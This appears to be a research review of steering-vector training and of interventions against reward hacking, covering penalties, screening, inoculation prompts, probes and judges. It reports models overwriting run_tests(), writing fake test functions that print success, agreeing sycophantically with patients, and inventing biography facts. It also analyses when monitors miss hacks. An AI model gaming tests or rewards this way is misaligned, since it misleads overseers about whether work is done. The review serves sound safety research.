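Adding the vector after the whole layer made the model perform only about as well as it did with a last-layer vector. This part of the gain comes from acting directly on the token scores. Adding the vector between attention and the MLP kept more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, which means that much of the effect depends on the MLP.

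They then tested attention in more detail. Each attention head computes weights from queries and keys, then uses them to output a weighted average of values from the different token positions. Adding the vector to the values of one particular head in Qwen restored the full gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, so the vector doesn't work by changing the attention weights.

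However, this head only passes the vector along. Because attention weights sum to 1, a constant c added to every value comes out unchanged:

0.7(a + c) + 0.3(b + c) = 0.7a + 0.3b + c

Whatever the head attends to, it adds another constant vector before the MLP. If that is right, a new vector trained at that point should do equally well, and it did, reaching 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama. No single head accounted for the remaining gain in Llama, but the new vector's success shows that the original vector doesn't depend on attention there either.

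In Qwen, the vector again promotes "To" at the start. It also makes the model more likely to write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and to begin a new line or a Python comment instead of continuing its sentence. Based on individual examples, the researchers suggest that this may keep the model from ending its answer too early, but they did not test this the way they tested "To".

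### Vectors in earlier layers

The best single vectors are in earlier layers, where many layers process the shift afterwards. The researchers tested whether those layers simply carry an early vector forward until it acts like the vector that training would have found there. They measured how a vector in one layer changed the activations in each later layer, and compared that change with the vector trained at the later layer. In Qwen, the cosine between the two was mostly below 0.2 after ten layers, so the change bore little resemblance to the trained vector.

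Yet the vectors in Qwen's earlier layers had similar effects by the last layer, where the average shifts caused by any two of them had a cosine of at least 0.75. Their cosine with the shift caused by the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. The researchers conclude that training produces a different mechanism in each layer. These mechanisms may still change the output in much the same way.

The direction within a layer also matters. At two middle layers of Qwen, the researchers trained additional vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original one and to each other. Each new vector did worse than the one before it, so training can't get the same result from just any direction.

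These findings cast doubt on a simpler analysis by Sinii and colleagues. They compared each vector in a Llama model with the unembedding rows of all tokens, and had a language model sort the 50 closest tokens into topics. The closest tokens were programming terms and names for layer 2, words about correctness for layer 17, and connectives such as "because" for layer 30. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the model checks its reasoning in the middle layers and links statements together near the end. But a language model can find a topic in almost any list, and they did not compare their results with those for random vectors. They also acknowledge that later layers can change the shift from the layer 2 vector before it reaches the unembedding.

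### Moving vectors between models

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also inserted one model's vectors, trained in all layers, into related models of the same size. Accuracy rose in 13 of 14 transfers, by 5% to 94% of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors. The table shows average accuracy for some of these transfers.

| Vectors from → inserted into | No vectors | Transferred vectors | Own vectors |
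|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's template | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, template from the main experiments | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 |

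The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions that improve mathematics. The two Llama rows differ only in the template, the fixed text that surrounds each problem. The base model's vectors raised the Instruct model's accuracy by 13.7 points with the template used to train them, but had no effect with the template from the main experiments. This suggests a more modest interpretation, that the vectors mostly helped the model handle one template, which may include giving the final answer in the form that the checker expects.

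The same could be true of other large gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.9% of MATH-500 before training and 57.5% with vectors. One constant shift per layer is unlikely to improve a model that much if it could hardly do any mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B more likely failed to answer in the required form.

### Does reinforcement learning only strengthen existing abilities?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning skills and only makes a model use those it already has. Sinii and colleagues cite this view as part of their motivation and consider their result evidence for it, though their main claim is about how few parameters are needed.

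The small number of parameters is weaker support than it seems, because the vectors had room to store anything the model learned from the rewards, old or new. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one pass through the training data takes about 314 steps, each with 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, so the rewards carry at most roughly 640,000 bits in total. The vectors contain 131,072 numbers, which can store about 2 million bits at 16 bits each.

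A constant vector can't multiply, solve equations, or respond to the specific problem, so the frozen weights must do all of that. But they might combine these operations in a way the untrained model never would have, which some people would call a new ability.

The best evidence comes from the experiments without any training. Greedy decoding and the single word "To" each recover a large part of the gain without changing weights or using rewards, so at least that part reflects what the untrained models could already do. Testing the rest would require giving the untrained model hundreds of attempts at each problem to see whether it ever solves the ones that the trained model solves reliably. Neither paper reports such a test or checks whether the vectors and full training succeed on the same problems. The two methods could have equal average scores while solving different problems.

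The main contrary evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where full training taught the model something that training only the vectors did not. All of these results also come from mathematics, and Sinii and colleagues expect that broader tests may reveal cases where vectors fall short.

Neither paper trained on problems with a loophole, but training only vectors seems unlikely to prevent reward hacking. Overwriting a test function takes a few lines of code that a capable model already knows how to write, and the model in *Steering RL Training* occasionally tried it before any training. If a constant vector can make the opening word of a better solution more likely, it can probably do the same for the opening lines of a hack. The developer could then remove the hack completely by switching the vectors off, but would also lose everything else the model had learned in that training.

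## Comparing interventions against reward hacking in a coding environment

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, December 2025) presents a benchmark built around the test-overwriting hack. "Steering" in the title means directing what a model learns during reinforcement learning, and the study tests no steering vectors. It compares penalizing answers that a monitor flags as hacks, leaving flagged answers out of the update (screening), and asking for the hack in training prompts (inoculation prompting). A method that uses steering vectors would need to do better than these simpler ones to be worth the extra effort.

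### The run_tests loophole

The model solves medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode in Python. Each prompt includes a note that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The environment defines this function to check the solution against the problem's test cases. But if the model's answer also defines run_tests(), Python uses the model's version and the real tests never run. The prompt doesn't describe this loophole. A developer could easily create it by accident by loading the tests first and then running the model's code in the same program.

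Passing the tests earns a reward of 3.0, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5. An honest solution and a successful hack therefore both earn 3.5, while an ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5. An answer counts as a hack only if it passes the model's own test function and fails the original tests. If the model overwrites the tests but still solves the problem, or overwrites them and fails its own version, the answer counts as an attempted hack.

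The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, for 200 GRPO steps. Each step used 16 of the 992 training problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. They had already removed the problems that the model always solved. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the remaining training problems and about 12% of the 113 test problems.

Before training, the model hardly ever overwrote the tests, but in every run without an intervention it learned to exploit this loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end of these runs, the models hacked on 79% of test answers, and on another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time. Some of the test functions the hacking models wrote returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some tested only the easy examples from the problem statement.

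A model that defines run_tests() may be honestly trying to complete the program, since the prompt mentions the function without showing it. The researchers argue against this explanation because the untrained model almost never defined the function. But reinforcement learning would reinforce a confused answer as readily as a deliberate hack if both passed. When the prompt explained that the function checks assertions and raises errors, the hack rate after training was only about 21%. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the original wording was somewhat unclear. Whether the model is confused or cheating, it learns to earn reward without solving the problem, which the interventions are supposed to prevent.

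### Penalties and screening under different monitors

In the penalty runs, the trainer lowered the reward of each flagged rollout by 3.0, the full reward for passing the tests. In the screening runs, it removed flagged rollouts from the group, so they contributed nothing to the update.

The ground-truth monitor flags exactly the answers that meet the definition of a hack. It shows what a perfect monitor could achieve, but it isn't a practical option because a developer who had it could use the original tests as the reward. The researchers also lowered its accuracy to 90% and 70% by randomly flipping some of its labels.

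The two realistic monitors were a probe and a judge. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations of layer 34. Its training data included hacks written by models that had already learned to hack, so a developer would need at least one spoiled training run to build it. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each answer with a prompt that listed overwriting the evaluation function as an example of hacking. Both therefore relied on knowledge of this particular hack. (Advantage Modification, which Wu and Tang (2026) study in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, uses a concept direction to penalize hacks, and prompt KL regularization, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, uses no monitor.)

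In the table, a run failed if its final model hacked on more than 20% of test answers. The study reports one failed run among the 15 with penalties and four among the 15 with screening. The screening figure for the weakened monitors is those four minus the failures with the probe and with the judge.

| Monitor | Failed runs with a penalty | Failed runs with screening | Coding skill after training |
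|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 of 3 (about 0% hacks) | 0 of 3 (0.9% hacks) | Above the no-loophole runs |
| Weakened to 90% or 70% | 1 of 6 (at 90%, where hacks averaged 15%) | 1 of 6 | Reduced, more by penalties than by screening |
| Probe | 0 of 3 (0% hacks) | 1 of 3 | Above the judge runs |
| Judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Well below the probe and ground-truth runs |

Penalties prevented hacking more often, even with a poor monitor. The judge's accuracy on hacks fell to about 50% during training, but the judge still flagged 85–95% of hacks, and no penalty run failed. However, the penalties reduced coding skill because the judge also flagged many honest answers.

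All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so penalizing an honest answer also discourages whatever was good about it, while screening only removes it from the training data. At equal monitor accuracy, screening left coding skill about 2.3 points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

With the ground-truth monitor, both interventions produced better coders than training with the loophole closed. The researchers did not expect this, and suggest that something like an attempted hack may occur even without the loophole, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. They tested neither idea.

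Penalties based on the probe also worked surprisingly well. Hacks almost disappeared even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training, while one of the three runs with the 90% accurate monitor failed. Each probe run contained at most three hacks among its 51,200 rollouts, so nearly all the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. If its false alarms fell mostly on answers that were beginning to resemble hacks, the penalties would have discouraged those answers too, which random false alarms can't do. But the difference between one failure in three runs and none in three could be chance. If exactly one of the six runs was going to fail whatever the monitor, there was an even chance that the failure would be in the 90% group.

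### How large a penalty has to be

In the failed penalty run, the model learned the hack even though the monitor stayed 90% accurate. The researchers attribute this to the average reward for hacking. Nine in ten hacks lose 3.0 and keep only the 0.5 for format, while the tenth keeps the full 3.5, so hacks average 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer gets 0.5, so hacking still gets more reward on average when the model can't solve the problem.

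Their calculation leaves out the monitor's false alarms, which lower the reward of wrong answers too. A more general condition, which the study doesn't derive, includes them. Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty. Suppose that the monitor flags a share ρ of hacks and a share φ of all other answers. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all of them, the average rewards are

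hack: R − ρP

wrong answer: −φP

correct answer: R − φP

A hack scores below a wrong answer on average only if

P > R / (ρ − φ)

A monitor with 90% accuracy on both kinds of answer has ρ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, so the penalty must exceed 1.25R. At 70% accuracy it must exceed 2.5R. If the monitor flags hacks no more often than other answers, no penalty is large enough. The study set P equal to R. The table shows the resulting average rewards, including the 0.5 for format.

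| Monitor | Hack | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | above 3.0 |
| 90% accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | above 3.75 |
| 70% accurate | 1.4 | −0.4 | 2.6 | above 7.5 |

The researchers propose a penalty of 4.0 for the 90% monitor, which would be just enough to deter hacks. With the 70% monitor, a penalty large enough to deter hacks would also heavily punish correct answers. At a penalty of 7.5, the three in ten correct answers that are wrongly flagged would score 3.5 − 7.5 = −4.0, far below an unflagged wrong answer. Even at the penalty the study used, they score 0.5, the same as an unflagged wrong answer, so the model often gets no credit for solving a problem.

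The condition is strictest on problems that the model never solves. When some of the other answers in a group are correct, a hack has more competition. If a share s of the other answers is correct, they average sR − φP, and a hack scores below that average when

P > (1 − s)R / (ρ − φ)

With P = R, the 90% monitor deters hacks on problems where more than 20% of honest attempts succeed, and the 70% monitor does so only where more than 60% succeed. The model started with an average of about 20% on the training problems. Many problems must have been well below that, and on those the penalty was too small from the start. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each group's advantages, so these thresholds are approximate.)

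*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a longer follow-up by the same researchers, similarly compares the average rewards for honest attempts and hacks. When hacking breaks out, the model solves about 35% of problems, so under the 90% monitor an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for a hack. The follow-up gives this difference as a reason the 90% monitor works. But GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so hacks can still earn more than honest attempts on hard problems, even if the model solves most of the easy ones.

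The thresholds don't predict the outcomes of individual runs. By this arithmetic, hacking should earn more reward under the 70% monitor than under the 90% monitor, yet the only failed penalty run had the 90% monitor. The policy has to sample an unpenalized hack before GRPO can reinforce hacking, and at a starting hack rate of 0.09% this depends on luck. In the failed run, a few unflagged hacks around step 50 raised the average reward for hacking above that of other answers, and by step 100 about 20% of rollouts were hacks.

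### Why screening can fail with a perfect monitor

In the December study, hacking still rose slowly in some of the runs screened with the ground-truth monitor, even though this monitor flags every hack and so should leave the model none to learn from. The follow-up trained ten seeds for 400 steps, and hacking broke out in four of them.

Both studies point to attempted hacks, which the monitor doesn't flag. Screening can make overwriting the tests look useful. Suppose ten answers overwrite the tests and ten don't, and two in each set solve the problem. If the other eight answers that overwrite the tests pass the model's own version, they are hacks, and screening removes them. Every remaining answer that overwrites the tests is then correct, compared with two in ten of the others. GRPO reinforces what the rewarded answers have in common, so it reinforces overwriting, even though overwriting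 didn't help solve the problem. Once the model overwrites the tests by habit, it can hack any problem it fails to solve.

A penalty doesn't have this effect. With the ground-truth monitor and P = R, the eight hacks stay in the group and earn 0.5, the same as the eight ordinary wrong answers. Overwriting then succeeds exactly as often as not overwriting, so it gains no advantage. A monitor that flags every overwritten test function, including those in correct answers, would also solve screening's problem. The follow-up moves toward this by pairing screening with monitors that flag more answers.

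Another weakness of screening is that a hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward, so it always has a positive advantage on a problem the model can't solve. A more accurate monitor misses fewer hacks, but screening never makes a hack less rewarding than a wrong answer. False alarms can add to the problem. In one failed run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the rollouts. Correct answers were already rare, so unflagged hacks soon dominated the small batches that remained.

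### What three seeds can show

If three out of three runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 63% at a one-sided 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 5%. Ten successes in ten runs would lower that bound to about 26%. For example, if ground-truth screening truly fails 40% of the time, the rate seen in the follow-up, three runs would still all succeed about 22% of the time. The follow-up also trained for longer, which may have raised the failure rate.

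The study's problem-by-problem significance tests don't account for this variation between runs. For the 90% penalty, hacks averaged 15% across the three runs. If two runs stayed at zero, the failed run must have hacked on about 45% of answers. If those hacks were spread over many different problems, a test over the 113 problems would show a highly significant difference between 15% and 0%. But a test over runs would have only three values, 0, 0 and 45, whose mean and standard error are both 15. The t-statistic would be 1, which is far from significant. The same caution applies to the finding that the ground-truth interventions produced better coders than the no-loophole runs.

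Pooling the monitors strengthens the comparison somewhat, but the evidence that penalties prevent hacking more reliably than screening is still weak. If both were equally likely to fail, at least four of the five failures among the 30 runs would be in screening runs about 16% of the time. The link between monitor accuracy and coding skill is better supported, because the researchers calculated it with one data point per run. The correlation was 0.83 across the screening runs and 0.75 across the penalty runs.

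Cost is one reason for the small number of seeds. A funding request on Manifund, a research funding site, puts the compute cost of the December study at $7,909. A user of the published code says there that the results replicate. The follow-up used 670 training runs, with ten seeds for each condition.

### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting requires only a system prompt during training, with no monitor. In the mildest prompt, the researchers told the model only that its sole objective was to pass the evaluation tests. In another, they presented the task as a check for weaknesses in the training environment and asked the model to exploit any loopholes. In a third, they explained that the model could define the evaluation function itself. They also combined this explanation with the other prompts.

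As intended, the models learned to hack in every run except one, which used the mildest prompt. When the prompt was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others had learned the hack almost completely. This fits the earlier analysis of preventative steering in reinforcement learning, in which the remaining hack rate depended on how far training had moved the weights.

Combining the mildest prompt with the explanation of the loophole gave the best protection but reduced coding skill the most. Also, a developer who knows enough to write that prompt could close the loophole instead.

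Anthropic reported much better results with inoculation in a 2025 study of its production training environments, but for a different outcome, wider misalignment. The study had shown that models that learn to hack on coding tasks can become misaligned on unrelated ones, as Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and inoculation was meant to prevent this. According to a passage quoted in *Three Effective Mitigations for Reward Hacking* (2026), presenting hacking as acceptable during training removed the wider misalignment even when the model learned to hack.

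*Steering RL Training* measured whether the model still hacks the same kind of problem without the prompt and did not test for wider misalignment, so the two results are compatible. A model that overwrites tests but behaves well elsewhere would be a success for a developer worried about misalignment, but not for one who needs code that reliably works.

It's less clear whether Anthropic's result extends to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, also tried inoculation, and the prompt that asked for hacks led to the highest average misalignment. But misalignment was low on all but one of their evaluations, and the error bars were fairly wide. In discussing the results, they agree that the experiments don't support a firm conclusion about inoculation.

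### Ten seeds and monitors that know less

Two papers from 2026 extend the December study. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, at ICLR, adds a medical conversation environment and reports that models trained with the best interventions code as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The longer follow-up, at ICML, also adds a biography-writing task. It is more cautious than the earlier work, concluding that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance.

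The follow-up's monitors for the coding environment use less information about the hack. The probe is trained to detect deception, on data unrelated to the coding problems. The judge, Qwen3 235B, receives a general description of reward hacking that doesn't mention overwriting tests. This is closer to the situation of a developer who hasn't yet discovered the first hack, although the judge's threshold was still set using examples of the hack.

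Penalties based on these monitors failed in most runs. After training, models penalized using the probe solved slightly fewer problems than before, and those penalized using the judge solved only slightly more.

The size of the penalty helps to explain this. On held-out answers from the coding environment, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of other answers. To make hacking worse than not hacking on unsolved problems, the penalty would therefore have to exceed 1/(0.51 − 0.096), or about 2.4, times the reward for passing the tests. The judge flagged 67% and 3.5%, which requires about 1.6 times the reward. The trainer set the penalty equal to the reward, so hacking had the higher expected reward on these problems from the start, and would have kept it even if the monitors had stayed as accurate.

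But the threshold is only part of the explanation. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy needs a penalty of 2.5 times the reward, about the same as the probe, yet it prevented hacks at least as well. Its errors are random, so the model can't learn which hacks the monitor will miss. The real monitors lost accuracy during training. Probes were more robust with screening than with penalties, so the paper recommends screening when the monitor is a probe.

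A probe trained on hacks from the same environment worked much better. The researchers built one from three unmonitored runs, and it suppressed hacking when they used it in new runs. This agrees with the December result, where the probe also came from models that had learned this hack. The new runs used training problems with a higher starting solve rate, 38% instead of 20%, which may also have helped.

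The choice of judge also affected the results, in a way ordinary benchmarks did not predict. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each identified about 67% of hacks before training. But models trained with a penalty solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

The researchers also varied the size of the penalty. A penalty of half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking, as the threshold would suggest for these monitors. Larger penalties prevented more hacking, but they also caused some runs to end with the model giving only incorrect answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and its maximum was twice the correctness reward.

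#### Easier problems

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs learned to hack on the standard problem set, which the model initially solved 20% of the time. On an equally large set of easier problems, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of runs learned to hack. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easier set, and the trained models solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems.

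Without a penalty, a hack scores (1 − s)R above the average of the other answers in its group, where s is the share of those answers that are correct. This advantage is smaller on easier problems, falling from 0.8R at a solve rate of 20% to 0.51R at 49%. It also shrinks during training as the model gets better at solving problems honestly.

The researchers extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems only delay the hack. Neither hacking nor coding skill changed much. In some runs, honest solutions seem to become common enough that the hack never spreads. Developers can't always use easier problems, since hard problems may be what the model is supposed to learn.

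### Sycophancy and invented biographies

In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions, and a judge compares each answer with a physician's. Every training prompt includes a leading question that suggests a correct diagnosis half of the time and an incorrect one otherwise. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with the physician and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The hack is sycophancy, in which the model accepts the patient's incorrect suggestion.

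Honesty earns a higher reward than the hack in this environment, but only if the model knows the right answer. When it doesn't, agreeing with the patient raises the reward from 0 to 0.5. Unlike test overwriting, sycophancy was present before training, so the researchers compared average hack rates instead of counting failed runs.

The first probe the researchers tried did not reduce sycophancy. It was trained on examples of a sycophantic persona, and at its original threshold it flagged 18% of hacks and 10% of other answers. They then lowered the threshold, switched from penalties to screening, and replaced hard questions with easier ones. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, to about the level of training without the loophole, and medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points. With similar changes, the judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without reducing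 accuracy.

The lowered threshold made the probe flag 75% of hacks, but also 48% of other answers. Accuracy fell only slightly despite the screening out of those honest answers. The improved conditions changed the training questions as well as the monitor, so the total reduction in hacking doesn't show the monitor's effect alone. The researchers removed the changes one at a time and found that each contributed.

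In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward combines a detail score based on the number of factual claims, the share of claims that a short Wikipedia extract supports, and a judge's rating of quality. The loophole comes only from the weights, which count detail twice. The model learned to fill its biographies with invented dates, awards and institutions. The table shows average test-set scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with ten seeds for the trained models.

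| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The paper counts a response as a hack if its correctness score is below 0.20 and its detail score is above 0.70. The improved judge eliminated hacking by this definition, lowering the hack rate by 86.2 points. But the correctness of the model's biographies rose by only 0.09, compared with 0.26 when it trained on the sound reward.

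The paper's performance measure doesn't show this loss clearly. It adds up the three scores and subtracts a little for overly simple text, so the hacking model's high score for detail makes up for its inventions. The unmonitored hacking model scored 1.46 on this measure, and the model trained with the improved judge scored 1.25.

The improved probe lowered the hack rate by only 9 points. It flagged 68% of hallucinations in its original data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better monitors reduced hack rates from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper reports only that some interventions brought hacking back to its level before training. That qualification was needed because the probe failed on biographies.

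### Other Qwen models that hardly learned to hack

All of these results come from Qwen3-4B, and *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, suggests they depend on the environment. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits required only a particular string in a comment, while others were difficult even for strong open models. The group tried many reinforcement learning setups, mostly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

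These models are larger than Qwen3-4B, so a lack of coding ability probably isn't the reason. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models that learn to hack one coding problem don't readily hack others. To test this, the group fine-tuned models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and evaluated them on the rest. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25%, but Qwen3-32B used fewer than 5%.

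In the run_tests environment, the same few lines of code hack every problem, and the prompt names the function to overwrite. Once GRPO has reinforced those lines on one problem, the model can reuse them unchanged to earn the full reward on the next. This probably explains why Qwen3-4B learned the hack within 100 steps while larger Qwen3 models struggled with EleutherAI's more varied exploits.

The uniform loophole also makes a monitor's task easier, because the few spoiled runs used to train a probe already contain the hack it must detect. With 26 different exploits, the probe would have to detect some that were missing from its training data. The biography probe missed most of the hacks that emerged, and its results may be a better guide to how a monitor would perform in that setting.

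## Penalizing hacks by a concept direction, compared with steering at generation

The most effective probes in the coding benchmark were trained on answers from models that already hacked. A steering vector, which a developer can compute from ordinary sentences before training begins, might replace such a probe. Wu and Tang test this idea in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. Their method, Advantage Modification, scores each rollout along a concept direction during training and lowers the reward of rollouts with high scores. It suppressed hacking much more than steering at generation, which pushes the activations away from such a direction while the model writes. However, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) brought hacking close to zero by steering alone, in a larger model whose weights they left unchanged.

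### A direction for taking shortcuts

Wu and Tang extracted directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and evaluation awareness (the suspicion of being tested). Each direction comes from 80 pairs of sentences that are similar in length and structure but differ in the concept. One shortcut pair involves a metric that counts closed support tickets. One sentence describes a plan to close tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. Wu and Tang computed each direction from the contrast between the activations on the two sides of the pairs. A rollout's score measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

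To choose among the three concepts, they followed the scores during training on an environment with a loophole. The shortcut score tracked the hack rate most closely. The deception score rose only modestly, and its values for hacking and honest rollouts overlapped considerably. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in one model and stayed largely flat in the other.

Tracking the hack rate over time is a fairly easy test for a direction to pass, because many other features of the answers also change as hacking spreads. A direction that picked up one of these, such as the length of the test functions, would also track the hack rate. The penalty requires a score that separates a hack from an honest answer to the same problem. The choice of direction also relied on training runs in which the models had learned to hack. The sentence pairs can be written without such runs, but a developer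 with only the pairs would have had to guess that "shortcut" would work better than "deception".

### From the score to the advantage

SV-Rescue adds its score to an advantage that GRPO has already computed. Despite its name, Advantage Modification intervenes one step earlier, before GRPO normalizes the rewards within the group. It has two variants, which in outline are

additive: r′ = r − penalty

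multiplicative: r′ = r × discount

The penalty grows with the shortcut score. The discount factor is a sigmoid, so it lies between 0 and 1, and it falls as the score rises. A coefficient α sets the strength of either variant. GRPO then computes the advantages from the modified reward r′ instead of the original reward r.

This example uses the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where a correct solution or a successful hack earns 3.5 and an ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5. The table shows the advantages in two hypothetical groups of four under the multiplicative variant. Honest answers keep 90% of their reward because their scores are low, and the hack keeps either 30% or 10%.

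| Group | Rollout | Reward | No discount | Hack keeps 30% | Hack keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Correct | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| | Hack | 3.5 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.63 |
| | Each of two wrong answers | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.74 | −0.55 |
| No correct answer | Hack | 3.5 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| | Each of three wrong answers | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.58 |

When the group contains a correct answer, even the mild discount pushes the hack's reward below average. When no answer is correct, the mild discount leaves the hack's advantage unchanged. It cuts the hack's reward from 3.5 to 1.05, but the wrong answers get only 0.45, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The hack falls below the wrong answers only if it keeps less than about 13% of its reward, and its advantage then becomes negative with the same magnitude. Probe penalties have the same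 kind of threshold.

This may explain why the effect of increasing the coefficient α was so abrupt. Wu and Tang found both variants largely ineffective up to α = 1. Between α = 1 and α = 2, the multiplicative variant's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9%, and it stayed at about that level for larger values. If the penalty had discouraged hacks in proportion to its size, the rate would have fallen more gradually.

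Wu and Tang give a different reason for the multiplicative variant's advantage over the additive one. The discount reduces high rewards the most, including those of hacks, and barely changes rewards near zero, while the additive penalty subtracts its offset from both. This is correct, but honest correct solutions also receive a reward of 3.5, so one that happens to score high for shortcuts loses as much under the discount as a hack with the same score. The protection of honest solutions therefore depends entirely on the shortcut score. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of probe penalties with up to 16 seeds per setting, measures this loss directly, as the average penalty on honest passing rollouts late in training.

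### Hack rates and coding skill

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small models from late 2024. They chose models released before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards became routine in post-training, so that any hacking would come from their own training runs.

Both models learned to hack in three phases. They first rewrote the test function with plausible test cases, but their own solutions failed those tests, so this earned no extra reward. They then went back to solving the problems honestly. When honest reward remained scarce, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time to print a success message without checking anything. Experiments that capped the reward for correct answers supported the idea that scarce reward causes the return to hacking. This agrees with the finding that easier problems make Qwen3-4B less likely to learn the hack.

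The table compares training with the loophole open and closed. All hack rates come from LeetCode test problems where the model could rewrite the tests, and all accuracies from problems where it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks / solved |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, plain GRPO | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Loophole open, multiplicative variant | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
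| Loophole closed, plain GRPO | 2.5% / 15.2% | 1.9% / 6.8% |
| Loophole closed, multiplicative variant | 2.7% / 15.0% | 1.8% / 6.8% |
| Loophole closed, steering at generation | 5.3% / 12.6% | 1.0% / 6.6% |

With the loophole open, the hack rate was 72.3% for Phi-4-mini with steering at generation and 47.8% for Llama with the additive variant. The other two combinations of model and method had rates between 53% and 65%. The multiplicative variant was clearly the best of the three interventions for both models.

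It also recovered most of the coding skill lost to hacking, making up 77% of the difference between the two plain GRPO runs for Phi-4-mini and 65% for Llama. If the test set has 113 problems, as in the original benchmark, the remaining difference is about four problems for one model and two for the other. But the hack rate of 24.9% is ten times that of the model trained without a loophole, so the intervention failed by the standard of *Steering RL Training*.

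The runs with the loophole closed test whether an intervention does harm when there is nothing to prevent. The multiplicative variant hardly changed accuracy on LeetCode or on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. Steering lowered Phi-4-mini's LeetCode accuracy by 2.6 points, which Wu and Tang consider within the sampling variance of the test set. That variance doesn't include differences between training runs, which were large in the other studies of this environment. Even the large gap between 72.3% and 24.9% could come from a single run in which the model found the hack late. That explanation is somewhat less likely because the hack rate stayed low as α increased beyond 2, and each value of α required separate training.

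### Would a penalty last longer?

Wu and Tang argue that steering at generation suppresses hacks less robustly than a penalty in the training signal. Steering isn't part of the gradient update, they say, so training can still change the weights in ways that get around the blocked direction. This explanation makes sense only if the steering was active during training, since a finished model's weights no longer change. If it was, the experiment compares two ways of suppressing hacks during training and doesn't test what steering can do for a finished model.

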